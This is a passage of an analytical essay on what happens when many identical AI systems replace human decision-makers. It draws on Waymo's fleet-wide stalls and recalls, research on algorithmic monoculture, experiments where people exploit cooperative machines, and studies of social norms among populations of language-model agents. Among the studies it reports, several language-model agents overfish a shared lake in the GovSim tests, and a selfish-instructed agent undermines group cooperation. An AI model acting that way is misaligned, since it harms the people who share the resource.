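City records show how the cars affected everyone else. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mention several cars. Stalled Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles in seven incidents, delaying one by 41 minutes. Another stalled car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and a third blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. The agency believes its records miss many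 incidents because staff were busy with the emergency, and it cautions that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

Waymo's hotline for emergency services became a second bottleneck. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. Waymo suspended its taxi service, but that did not clear the cars that were already stuck, and incident reports peaked afterwards, between 6 and 8 p.m.

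The stalls were a fleet effect, because the cars had handled dark signals all afternoon and began to stall when too many of them sent requests for help at once. Dusk fell and traffic worsened at about the same time, so the backlog of requests may not have been the only cause. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the failure appeared to lie in Waymo's operations and not in the cars' software. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free them in the right order, which is difficult if the system handles each car on its own. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars obstructed traffic or how many cars it runs per remote worker.

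Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden surges in requests, and it can now tell its cars when a whole region has lost power. The company's director of product management told the supervisors that those cars no longer need to ask a human before crossing a dark junction, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This should keep the same queue from forming. It also removes a human check when junctions are most chaotic, so the software has to make the right decision, because every car will rely on it.

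### Gridlock on 4 July 2026

Six months later, crowds leaving the Independence Day fireworks filled the roads of the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of stranded Waymo cars, some of which ran out of power and needed a tow. Many people in the area lost phone service. Koopman told the station that a car without a connection cannot get help, and that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free a hundred cars at once.

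The evidence for a fleet effect is weaker here than for the blackout. The bridge was closed, people reportedly sat in traffic for hours, and Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Without figures on requests and waiting times, nobody outside the company can tell whether a queue for help formed again. One passenger described a street with a row of Waymos and not a single normal car. A company can have a tiny share of a city's traffic but close to 100% of the traffic on one street, especially when an event draws many of its customers to the same place.

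### Mistakes that each car repeats

Other incidents come from a single mistake that any car in the fleet can make. In November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The second concerns cars that did not stay stopped when signalled to by police directing traffic at junctions. Waymo was still working on a remedy for that fault at the end of the month.

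According to Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, California's motor vehicle department cited two incidents for its freeway ban, which took effect on 11 November. Three cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and one had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280. Kelety dates the three-car incident to 5 November, so it is unclear whether it is the one Waymo dates to the 9th.

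A single car could make any of these mistakes with no other robotaxi nearby, so a thorough test of one car could find them. Twice as many cars would make them about twice as often. In the blackout, each extra request also lengthened the wait for the others, so the harm could grow faster than the fleet. The three cars in one construction closure are a borderline case. Nothing suggests that they got in each other's way, but three human drivers would have been less likely to all misread it.

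The hand-signal fault could also become a shared failure. Police had to direct traffic at San Francisco junctions during the blackout. In another blackout, cars that cannot reliably follow an officer's hand signals would all have trouble at the same time.

Identical software has a real advantage here, since one fix reaches every car and nobody can update a city's human drivers overnight, but the fix has to work. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 2 July and published by NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, contains Waymo's description of cars entering freeway construction zones and driving through them at speed. Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but the three further entries came three days later, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). For now, the company's remedy is to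 keep the cars off freeways.

Penalties also apply to every car at once. When a human driver ignores a road closure, the state can suspend that driver's licence. California's order removed a whole fleet from the freeways, which was tolerable because the fleet made up so little of the traffic. If copies of one system drove most of the cars, suspending them would strand the city, so a regulator might hesitate even when the fault was serious.

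### The crash record and the traffic in which Waymo earned it

Waymo has a very good crash record. Its latest comparison covers more than 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco up to the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 avoided crashes, which implies that the cars had about 185 and human drivers would have had about 1,026. There were 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists.

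Waymo obtains such figures by comparing the crash rate of its driverless cars with a benchmark for human drivers on surface streets. It counts crashes regardless of fault, which is stricter than the at-fault counts in many simulation studies. An earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, so the cars evidently cope well with people where drivers depend most on one another.

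The comparison leaves out the harms described above. A stalled car that delays an ambulance causes no crash, so it is not counted, and a benchmark for surface streets does not cover closed freeway lanes.

The cars also set this record while making up a very small share of traffic. In 2022 driverless cars covered 7 million miles in San Francisco, or 0.2% of all driving there (SFCTA, 2023), which implies a citywide total of about 3.5 billion miles a year. By early 2026 Waymo was driving a little over 4 million miles a week across all its cities, or about 210 million a year. Even if all those miles had been in San Francisco, they would have been only about 6% of the city's 2022 total, and the true share was lower. The crash figures are therefore strong evidence about a few copies driving among many humans, who can still brake for them and steer around them.

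Waymo estimates that at that scale its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. A few evenings of gridlock a year would hardly cancel this benefit. An earthquake might cancel it if thousands of stopped cars kept fire engines from reaching the fires, but an event that rare does not show up in an average over 270 million miles.

### One model, many decision-makers

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same problem in hiring and lending, where many firms may use one algorithm to judge applicants. They call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse even if it is more accurate than each human judge it replaces.

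Suppose, for example, that two firms each hire one person from a pool with one outstanding applicant. A human recruiter misses her 20% of the time, and an algorithm misses her 10% of the time. If the firms use separate recruiters whose mistakes are independent, both miss her 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If both use the same algorithm, they always miss her together, so she goes unhired 10% of the time.

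| | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of hiring her with a recruiter | 48% | 44% |
| Chance of hiring her with the algorithm | 54% | 45% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so, as in the prisoner's dilemma, both adopt it and end up with a 45% chance instead of 48%. The loss disappears if the algorithm overlooks her less than 4% of the time, so a good enough shared model is better than independent but mediocre judges. The same holds for a fleet whose cars hardly ever need help, even in a blackout.

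*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) considers shared models from the applicant's side. If three firms each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, all three wrongly reject one applicant in a thousand when their mistakes are independent, but one in ten when they share a model. Each firm's error rate is the same in both cases, so no audit of a single firm would reveal the difference. The researchers divide the observed rate at which all firms reject the same applicant by the rate expected if mistakes were independent, which gives 100 for the shared model in this example. In their experiments, models trained on the same data reliably failed the same individuals more often. Building different models on the same large pretrained model gave mixed results, depending on how the researchers adapted it.

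Monoculture also has benefits for applicants. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, analysed a large market in which applicants have preferences among firms. A shared algorithm led firms to choose worse applicants on the whole, but more applicants got their first choice, since anyone the algorithm rated highly could choose any firm.

Later tests on commercial systems suggest that buying from several suppliers gives only limited protection. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined systems that classify text, images and speech, using 11 datasets. Some users got a wrong result from every system. When one system improved, the gains went mostly to people whom another system already classified correctly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in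 *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Training models on one another's output could make them even more alike.

None of these studies tested cars, and driving companies collect much of their own data, which may make their errors less alike. But San Francisco expects several more robotaxi operators, and their cars could still depend on the same services, which none of the companies controls. The blackout of December 2025 also knocked out mobile phone networks, which remote staff may need to reach any company's cars.

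## How people change their behaviour around machines

The proof that exact copies change nothing assumes that the remaining people behave as before, but they may not. They can exploit machines they expect to yield, give up habits such as taking turns because machines make them unnecessary, or imitate the machines. Exploitation mainly disadvantages the machine and its passengers. Lost habits can also harm people when they meet each other, and imitation can spread good or bad driving.

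### Exploiting a partner that cooperates

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which almost 2,000 online participants played simple games for money. Each participant knew whether the other player was a person or an AI agent. The agent was a simple clone that copied how people had behaved in the same games.

In the trust game, the first player can either stop, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player then chooses between giving both players 70 points and taking 100 while the first player gets none. The equal split was chosen by 75% of second players when a person had trusted them and by 34% when the AI agent had. They had expected the agent to be at least as cooperative as a person, since 83% predicted that the agent would trust them and 79% predicted that a person would.

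A first player that trusts 74% of the time, as people did, earns about 47 points on average when second players treat it as a person. When they treat it as a machine, it earns about 25, which is less than the 30 it would get by never trusting anyone.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
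| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity (final move) | 43% | 22% |

In the stag hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner earns more than that partner but less than by cooperating. People's behaviour towards human and AI partners did not differ significantly in this game, which suggests that they wanted the money more than they wanted to beat a machine. In the reciprocity game, the partner first takes a risk with nothing extra to gain from it, and the other player then makes the final move. People who used that move to take everything felt much less guilty if the partner was an AI agent.

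Four of the nine experiments repeated the trust game and chicken with new descriptions of the agent. Some participants learned that the agent's winnings went to an institution, but they still exploited it in the trust game. In chicken, more people cooperated than before. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the pandemic. The exploitation effect is therefore least certain in chicken, the game that most resembles two cars meeting.

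How people treat machines also varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, and compared them with the earlier American participants. In Japan, 56% of second players returned an AI agent's trust and 66% returned a person's, a difference that could be due to chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated with agents and people at almost identical rates. Japanese participants who exploited an agent also reported more guilt than Americans who did so (2.5 compared with 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 6).

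Japan may not be a complete exception. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) found that people in both Japan and the United States cooperated less with machines than with humans. The gap narrowed when the machine's virtual face matched the participant's ethnicity, and closed when the machine expressed cooperative emotions, such as joy after both sides cooperated.

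How people treat a machine depends on how it behaves as well as on whether it is labelled a machine. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 people play a prisoner's dilemma in which the players could exchange messages first. Some played against agents built on language models. People cooperated less with agents that always cooperated than with other people. They cooperated about as much with "fair" agents, which weighed the common interest against their own and occasionally broke a promise, as with people. The broken promises may not be the cause, since the fair agents also wrote different messages. Even if they are, a self-driving car could not safely earn people's respect by sometimes failing to brake.

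### Pedestrians who know that the car will stop

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies the game of chicken to a pedestrian and a car. Today pedestrians usually wait, even where they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted and pedestrians have far more to lose in a crash. If they know that an automated car will stop whenever it has room to brake, they can step out and expect it to yield every time. Streets full of such cars would then be slow for the cars and pleasant to walk in, unless planners fenced off the pavements.

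Whether pedestrians gain by stepping out in front of traffic depends on the share of cars that are automated and on whether pedestrians can recognise them. As a rough calculation, suppose that a pedestrian gains 1 point by crossing at once and loses 10,000 in a collision, and that human drivers fail to stop for 1% of the people who step out. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the risk of a collision is below about 1 in 10,000, so nobody does it in front of human drivers. If automated cars always stop but look like other cars, the risk is 0.01(1 − p), where p is the automated share, and stepping out becomes worthwhile only when p passes about 99%. If pedestrians can recognise automated cars, stepping out in front of them is worthwhile however few there are.

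The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports that Millard-Ball expected pedestrians to keep waiting to cross at first, because they would not be able to tell self-driving cars from human-driven ones. Waymo's cars, however, have conspicuous sensors that could make them easy to recognise.

The other assumption, that the car always stops, has not held up well. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, describes how Waymo cars often drove on when the journalist Geoffrey Fowler tried to use a marked crossing in San Francisco. The cars stopped about three times in ten over more than 20 attempts, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?* A year later, WSJ's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) confirmed one pedestrian's suspicion that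 Waymo had made its cars more aggressive. A company can make its cars yield less if they yield too readily, so pedestrians may never be able to rely on them to stop.

### When machines make a habit unnecessary

Two people who repeatedly meet on a narrow road can take turns giving way. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) tested how driver assistance affects this turn-taking. In the experiment, 150 pairs of people recruited online drove small robot cars by remote control. Each pair played ten rounds, starting from opposite ends of a single-lane road, and each driver earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the far end quickly. Leaving the road to let the other car pass cut a car's speed by 75%.

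In the main experiment, 120 pairs drove under one of four conditions:

- with only a warning when the cars came close
- with automatic braking, which stopped the car once and left the rest to the driver
- with automatic steering, which swerved off the road at the last moment
- with both systems

Both drivers in a pair had the same equipment and knew it. Half the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

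Automatic braking gave drivers time to work out who would give way. When drivers exchanged no messages, one gave way to the other in 34.6% of rounds under manual control and 48.6% with automatic braking. With automatic steering, this fell to 4.7%, because both drivers usually kept going until their cars swerved. Crashes also became rarer. The table shows how often drivers took turns over successive rounds.

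| Assistance | Took turns, no messages | Took turns, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both systems | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic steering changes drivers' incentives. Suppose two drivers are on course to collide. Each gets 10 points for a clear run, loses 4 points by swerving, and gets nothing in a crash. With manual steering, each driver should do the opposite of what the other does. If the cars swerve automatically when both drivers go straight, and each driver loses only 3 points, they get 7 each, compared with 6 for swerving themselves. Going straight is then the better choice whatever the other driver does.

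Automatic steering solved the same problem that taking turns solves, and the drivers who had it earned more than anyone else, including the pairs who took turns under manual control.

The pairs with both systems are better evidence that something besides money changed. Their cars braked and then swerved, which took longer than giving way early, so the pairs would have earned the most by taking turns. Yet they took turns in only 5.3% of rounds, even when they could message each other, and they wrote to each other much less than manual drivers did.

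Another 30 pairs had automatic steering for only half the game. For 15 of them, the researchers switched it on after round five, and drivers soon stopped giving way. For the other 15, they switched it off after round five, and drivers did not give way significantly more often in the remaining five rounds. The test was small and cannot distinguish a slow recovery from no recovery. The second group had also started the game with automatic steering, so they had no habit of taking turns to return to.

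*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared robot cars with virtual ones, using 120 pairs of participants. When participants steered manually and could send messages, those driving real robots crashed in 10.7% of rounds and took turns in 24.7%, while those driving virtual cars crashed in 22.7% and took turns in 17.3%. Studies that use only virtual cars may misjudge how considerate people are. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in either setting.

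In all these games, both drivers were people using the same device. The games show that a device can keep a habit from forming between its users, but not that people who get used to automated cars will then give way less to human strangers. That second possibility is more worrying for a road shared with clones.

### People who set a machine's behaviour in advance

People may be more considerate when they decide how a machine will act for them than when they act themselves. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) describes experiments by Celso de Melo, Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella, in which 1,225 volunteers faced a conflict between their own interest and the group's. Volunteers cooperated more when they programmed their vehicles than when they drove. The resulting paper, *Human Cooperation When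 Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, explains that short-term selfish rewards stand out less when people are programming.

The same team had expected the opposite, but other work supports the result. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) found in four studies that people made fairer decisions when they bargained through a programmed agent. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* found that participants cooperated more when they programmed a vehicle in advance. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cautions that results in this field depend on the kind of interaction.

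This is compatible with Karpus and colleagues' findings, because the people who choose a car's policy are different from those who meet it on the road. The two results suggest that owners would choose generous cars and strangers would take advantage of them. They also weigh against choosing a policy by copying human drivers, since recordings capture what drivers do in the moment, when they are most selfish.

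In practice, manufacturers and governments will make many of these choices, as de Melo points out, but passengers will still give instructions. Millard-Ball imagines 70,000 people leaving the Super Bowl who each tell their car to circle the block until they reach the kerb. The circling cars would jam the streets even if each one drove with perfect courtesy.

### How drivers treat automated cars on real roads

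*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides the most direct road evidence on exploitation. The researchers searched 25,906 recorded scenes from Waymo's public dataset for drivers who moved into the lane just ahead of another car. They found 706 such cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of human drivers nearby. The median gap was 7.6 metres ahead of the Waymo car and 9.6 metres ahead of a human driver. The gap was under 10 metres in 68% of the Waymo cases and 52% of the human ones.

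Drivers may have squeezed in because they trusted the Waymo car to brake, but there are other possible explanations. In 91% of the Waymo cases, the car cutting in was going at least as fast as the Waymo car, so the gap was not closing. Cars cutting in were typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car, compared with 3.8 km/h faster than a human driver, and a driver who is pulling away needs less room. Alhuraish and colleagues found that the difference in gaps remained when they compared cases where the car behind was travelling at similar speeds, but they did not control for how much faster the car cutting in was going. Gaps under 5 metres, the most extreme, were rarer ahead of the Waymo car (9.1% against 14.4%), which would be surprising if drivers were simply bullying it.

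The measurements need some caution. In the Waymo cases, the median for the smallest distance during the manoeuvre is 12.1 metres, which is larger than the median gap at the start. That is impossible if both figures measure the distance between bumpers, as the paper defines them.

Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, also warn of inaccuracies in this dataset and present their study of 7,636 lane changes mainly as a method. They sorted drivers into a cooperative and a less cooperative group, and a larger proportion of Waymo cars than of human drivers fell into the cooperative group. Private and common interests conflicted in only about 4% of cases for the car changing lanes and 11% for the car behind it.

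Chung and colleagues describe an earlier field test with 18 participants, in which people accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter headways around automated vehicles. They also describe an analysis of recorded traffic in which human drivers followed automated cars more closely. Findings conflict on whether people drive more steadily behind such cars. One field experiment with nine drivers found smoother traffic and a lower crash risk, while Alhuraish and colleagues cite an analysis of Waymo data that found more volatile driving.

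An automated car that drives exactly like a person could still make traffic less stable, just because people trust it enough to follow it more closely. The car-following formula from earlier, with both response strengths at 0.5, is a rough model of the human driver behind. In this model, the driver damps a disturbance at a time gap of 1.3 seconds but amplifies it at 1.1 seconds.

In one field experiment that Chung and colleagues review, people responded differently to automated cars only when they could see that the cars were automated. People might therefore behave no differently around an unmarked car whose AI imitates human drivers, at least until they learned to recognise its driving.

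### Copying the machine

Evidence that people imitate automated cars is thin. According to Slashdot, Philip Koopman, the safety expert who commented on the San Francisco stalls, suggested that Waymo's cars could stop conspicuously for pedestrians to encourage human drivers to do the same. Nobody appears to have tested this idea.

Wang and colleagues offer some indirect support. Of all the beliefs they measured, people's estimate of how often other participants cooperated was most closely linked to their own cooperation. If drivers also go by what they think everyone does, a growing number of courteous cars could make courtesy seem more normal, and pushy ones could make it seem less so. But the link is a correlation, and the estimates were about other people, so it is unclear whether drivers would count machines as part of "everyone".

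On the circular track, drivers behind the controlled car drove more steadily because the car in front of them was steady. Researchers could easily mistake this ordinary following for imitation. To show imitation, a study would have to find that people still drive differently after the automated car has gone.

### From a few machines to many

People may behave differently around automated cars today partly because the cars are new to them. A driver may cut in to see what happens, or keep well clear because they are nervous, and both reactions should fade with experience. The Waymo scenes last a few seconds each and the field experiments involved few drivers, so they cannot show how behaviour changes over months.

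The stakes were also much lower in the laboratory than they are on the road. A player gained 60 cents by betraying a partner in the trust game, and a crash between robot cars cost at most $1.50 and hurt nobody. Fear of injury should make people more careful around real cars. But the more reliably a car brakes, the less people have to fear, so they may exploit the safest cars most readily.

Experience may then make exploitation worse. Forcing a way past one clone shows a driver how every copy will react, because they all follow the same policy, whereas forcing a way past one human stranger reveals little about the next. Experience can also reduce exploitation, since people would quickly learn not to push in if the whole fleet firmly held its place.

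As clones spread, fewer human drivers remain to exploit them. If cars meet at random and clones make up a share p of traffic, a person merges in front of a clone in p(1 − p) of all merges. That is about 5% of merges when clones are 5% of traffic, 25% when they are half of it, and none when they have replaced every driver. Exploitation by drivers could therefore peak halfway through the transition. Pedestrians and cyclists could still exploit clones after full replacement, when every car they met would be one.

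Chung and colleagues varied the share of automated cars in a simulation, and cooperation grew over repeated lane changes at every share. But they estimated the drivers' preferences from roads where automated cars were still rare. If, as the share rises, people come to value courtesy less or learn new tactics, the simulation would not capture the change. Companies might also change the cars' policy in response, as Waymo has, and people would then adapt to the new policy.

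## Social norms among populations of imitating AI systems

Two drivers who keep meeting on a narrow road can take turns because each can return the favour, but strangers who meet only once depend on norms. A norm is a pattern of behaviour that people keep up because they expect it of one another, and because some of them respond to violations even though doing so leaves them worse off. They may rebuke the violator, refuse to cooperate or call the police. Societies also have informal rules about how to respond. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls these metanorms and notes that they vary substantially between societies.

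A convention needs less enforcement than a norm. Where everyone drives on the right, a driver who moves to the left puts himself in danger, so the convention would last even if nobody punished him. Queueing is a norm, because a person who jumps the queue gains by it unless somebody objects. Clones can keep a convention going just by following it, but to keep a norm going, some of them may also have to punish those who break it.

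### Why a clone may comply without punishing

When punishment deters people from breaking a rule, there are few violations to punish. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) models an extreme case. Two members of a group, a potential victim and a bystander, meet somebody who would break one of the group's rules if he could get away with it. Members who are willing to punish signal this in every encounter, at a small loss to themselves. The would-be offender sees the signal and breaks the rule only when the bystander is unwilling to punish. A recording of this group would show many people obeying the rule and some breaking it, but nobody being punished.

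In real life people do punish some violations, but a clone's failure to punish may hardly affect its imitation error, like the missing braking in the merging example. If one recorded situation in a thousand contains a violation, and people punish 40% of the violations they see, a clone that never punishes has an average error of only 0.0008.

The model also suggests that clones could end up bluffing. Willing punishers display their signal in every encounter, so a clone trained on the recording would copy the signal without ever seeing the punishment it threatens. The bluff would deter people until someone tested one clone, which would reveal that all of them were bluffing.

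In the experiments in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, the first participants in a chain learned only that an action, such as eating poisonous berries, was inadvisable. Each generation then taught the next. By the fourth generation, participants inferred that the action was forbidden and punishable, partly because teachers increasingly passed on orders without reasons. A clone that copies movements doesn't make this inference, but a language model might, since its training text is full of orders, complaints and arguments about who deserves what.

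Enforcement can also arise from compliance. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much enforcement is very simple: people find familiar behaviour pleasant and unexpected behaviour unpleasant, and are less friendly to whoever surprises them. A clone already contains an estimate of what people usually do, so engineers could have it object to unlikely behaviour. But it would then also object to justified exceptions, such as an ambulance driving through a red light.

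### An illustration: when cheating starts to pay

Suppose a driver gains 1 point by jumping a queue at a motorway exit. One randomly chosen bystander sees each queue-jump. 40% of the population punish any queue-jumping they see, and a punished driver loses 5 points. The expected penalty is 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, which is more than the gain, so nobody jumps the queue.

Now let clones that never cheat and never punish replace a share p of the population. The expected penalty becomes

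5 × 0.4 × (1 − p) = 2(1 − p),

and cheating starts to pay once p passes 0.5. The clones still don't cheat, but all the remaining people do.

| Share of clones | Expected penalty | Cheats in the population, if everyone gains 1 point | Cheats, if gains vary evenly from 0 to 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 1.50 | 0% | 19% |
| 49% | 1.02 | 0% | 25% |
| 51% | 0.98 | 49% | 25% |
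| 75% | 0.50 | 25% | 19% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

In the third column, violations don't rise until clones make up half the population. They then jump to nearly half the population and fall again as clones replace the people who commit them. If the 40% who punish are too principled to cheat, the peak is just under 30%. The last column is probably more realistic, because some people gain more from cheating than others. There, violations are p(1 − p) of the population, so they rise from the start, but they also peak when clones make up half the population.

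This clone would score very well in a lone-copy test, since it never cheats and one missing punisher makes no difference. A test at full replacement would also show no violations. Yet a fully replaced population has an exploitability of 1 point per opportunity, because the first newcomer who cheats will go unpunished every time.

The calculation assumes that people know the penalty and act on it. In practice they would find out slowly, so violations might lag well behind the share of clones.

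### Second-order free riders

Theorists of cooperation knew about this weakness long before clones became a concern. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, explain it with the donor game, in which players meet in random pairs and one can give up c so that the other gains b. If donors help only those who have helped others, helping benefits the donor as long as qb > c, where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record. This rule keeps out first-order free riders, who take help and give none.

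Checking records does not keep out players who help everyone. Theorists call these players second-order free riders because they leave punishment to others. When there are no ordinary free riders, they earn exactly as much as players who check records, so nothing stops their numbers from growing. Once they are common enough, ordinary free riders can exploit them.

The clone in the illustration is a second-order free rider. If a share p of donors help everyone regardless of their record, a free rider loses help only from the other donors, and the condition becomes qb(1 − p) > c. When each gift is worth twice its cost (b = 2c) and everyone's record is known (q = 1), the condition fails once p reaches 0.5, the same threshold as before.

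More elaborate norms can keep cooperation stable. If reputations are either good or bad, eight types of norm can do this, and all eight require people to refuse help to someone with a bad reputation and let them keep their own good reputation when they do. A clone that helps everybody therefore breaks such a norm, even though it appears to follow it.

The damage is harder to undo because punishing a cheat leaves the punisher worse off. Punishers lose nothing while nobody cheats, but just past the threshold in the illustration, a punisher sees a cheat in nearly half of all encounters and loses out each time. Some punishers will give up, and if enough of them do, removing the clones will not restore the norm.

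The obvious solution is to build clones that punish violations. Punishing slightly more than 20% of those they see, half the human rate, would be enough to keep the expected penalty above 1 point whatever the share of clones. They could also report violations and leave the penalty to the police, which might take almost no effort for a car with cameras.

### Conventions among copies of one language model

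Language models are the closest thing to pure imitators of humans that researchers can cheaply put into large groups. They learn mostly by imitating human text, but later training changes them. In most experiments on such groups, every agent runs the same model, so these experiments test the case where AI systems have replaced all the humans.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and had each choose one of ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents had a record of their last five encounters but were not told that they belonged to a group. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round, while Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

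The groups chose some letters more often than others, although all the letters were equally good. With only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M about half the time (50.8%). By its third encounter this had risen to 56.3%, and whole populations then drifted towards M. The cause was how the model reacts to failure. An agent that had played M, then Q, and failed both times went back to M 84.8% of the time, while one that had played Q, then M, and failed both times went back to Q only 45.1% of the time.

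Ashery and colleagues conclude that testing isolated agents does not easily reveal collective bias, and that alignment needs testing at group level. Their own figures, however, show a simpler way to detect this particular bias. It is a property of a single agent's policy, so giving one agent the right two-step history reveals it.

The researchers also tested how easily a minority could overturn a convention. After a group had settled on one letter, they added agents that always used the other. In similar human experiments, a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. Among language models, the figure ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. The 2% was a single agent among 48 copies of Llama 3. Groups of Llama 3.1 that had settled on the weaker letter abandoned it even when no such agents were added.

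Critics have argued that such behaviour is indistinguishable from data leakage, in which models reproduce what they absorbed in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that leakage would not explain the tipping points or why individually unbiased agents develop a collective bias. The dispute matters less for deployment than for theory, because a group that one member can tip is fragile wherever its habits came from.

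### Sharing a lake

Following a convention requires no sacrifice, so these results don't show whether agents will restrain themselves for the common good. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cooperate or Collapse* with a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the stock returns to 100 tons every month. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons the next month and 40 the month after, when the agents catch all the fish that are left.

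The researchers ran this and two equivalent scenarios five times each, for twelve simulated months. GPT-4o sustained the resource in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never did, and several emptied the lake in the first month.

According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), it helped considerably to tell agents in the prompt that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues call this universalization, the word the Melting Pot researchers use for full replacement. In effect, each agent had to imagine a population of its own copies. Letting agents talk also helped, reducing overuse by 21%.

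The most relevant test for norms put a newcomer with selfish instructions into a group of four GPT-4o agents that had already had three months to cooperate. The share of runs in which the resource survived fell from 53% to 33%. In one run the four persuaded the newcomer to limit itself to a sustainable catch, so the agents can enforce a norm by persuasion, but they had no way to fine anyone in the game.

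### Cooperation over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether cooperation improves when successful agents pass on their methods. Twelve agents played the donor game for twelve rounds, and every gift doubled in value. The richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The process ran for ten generations, and the researchers compare this succession to companies releasing successive models.

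Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that reliably improved on average, though it improved in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave away an average of 50% to 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that improvement depends on a threshold of initial generosity, though five runs are limited evidence for one. GPT-4o agents grew less generous with each generation, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents made weak gains that sometimes collapsed.

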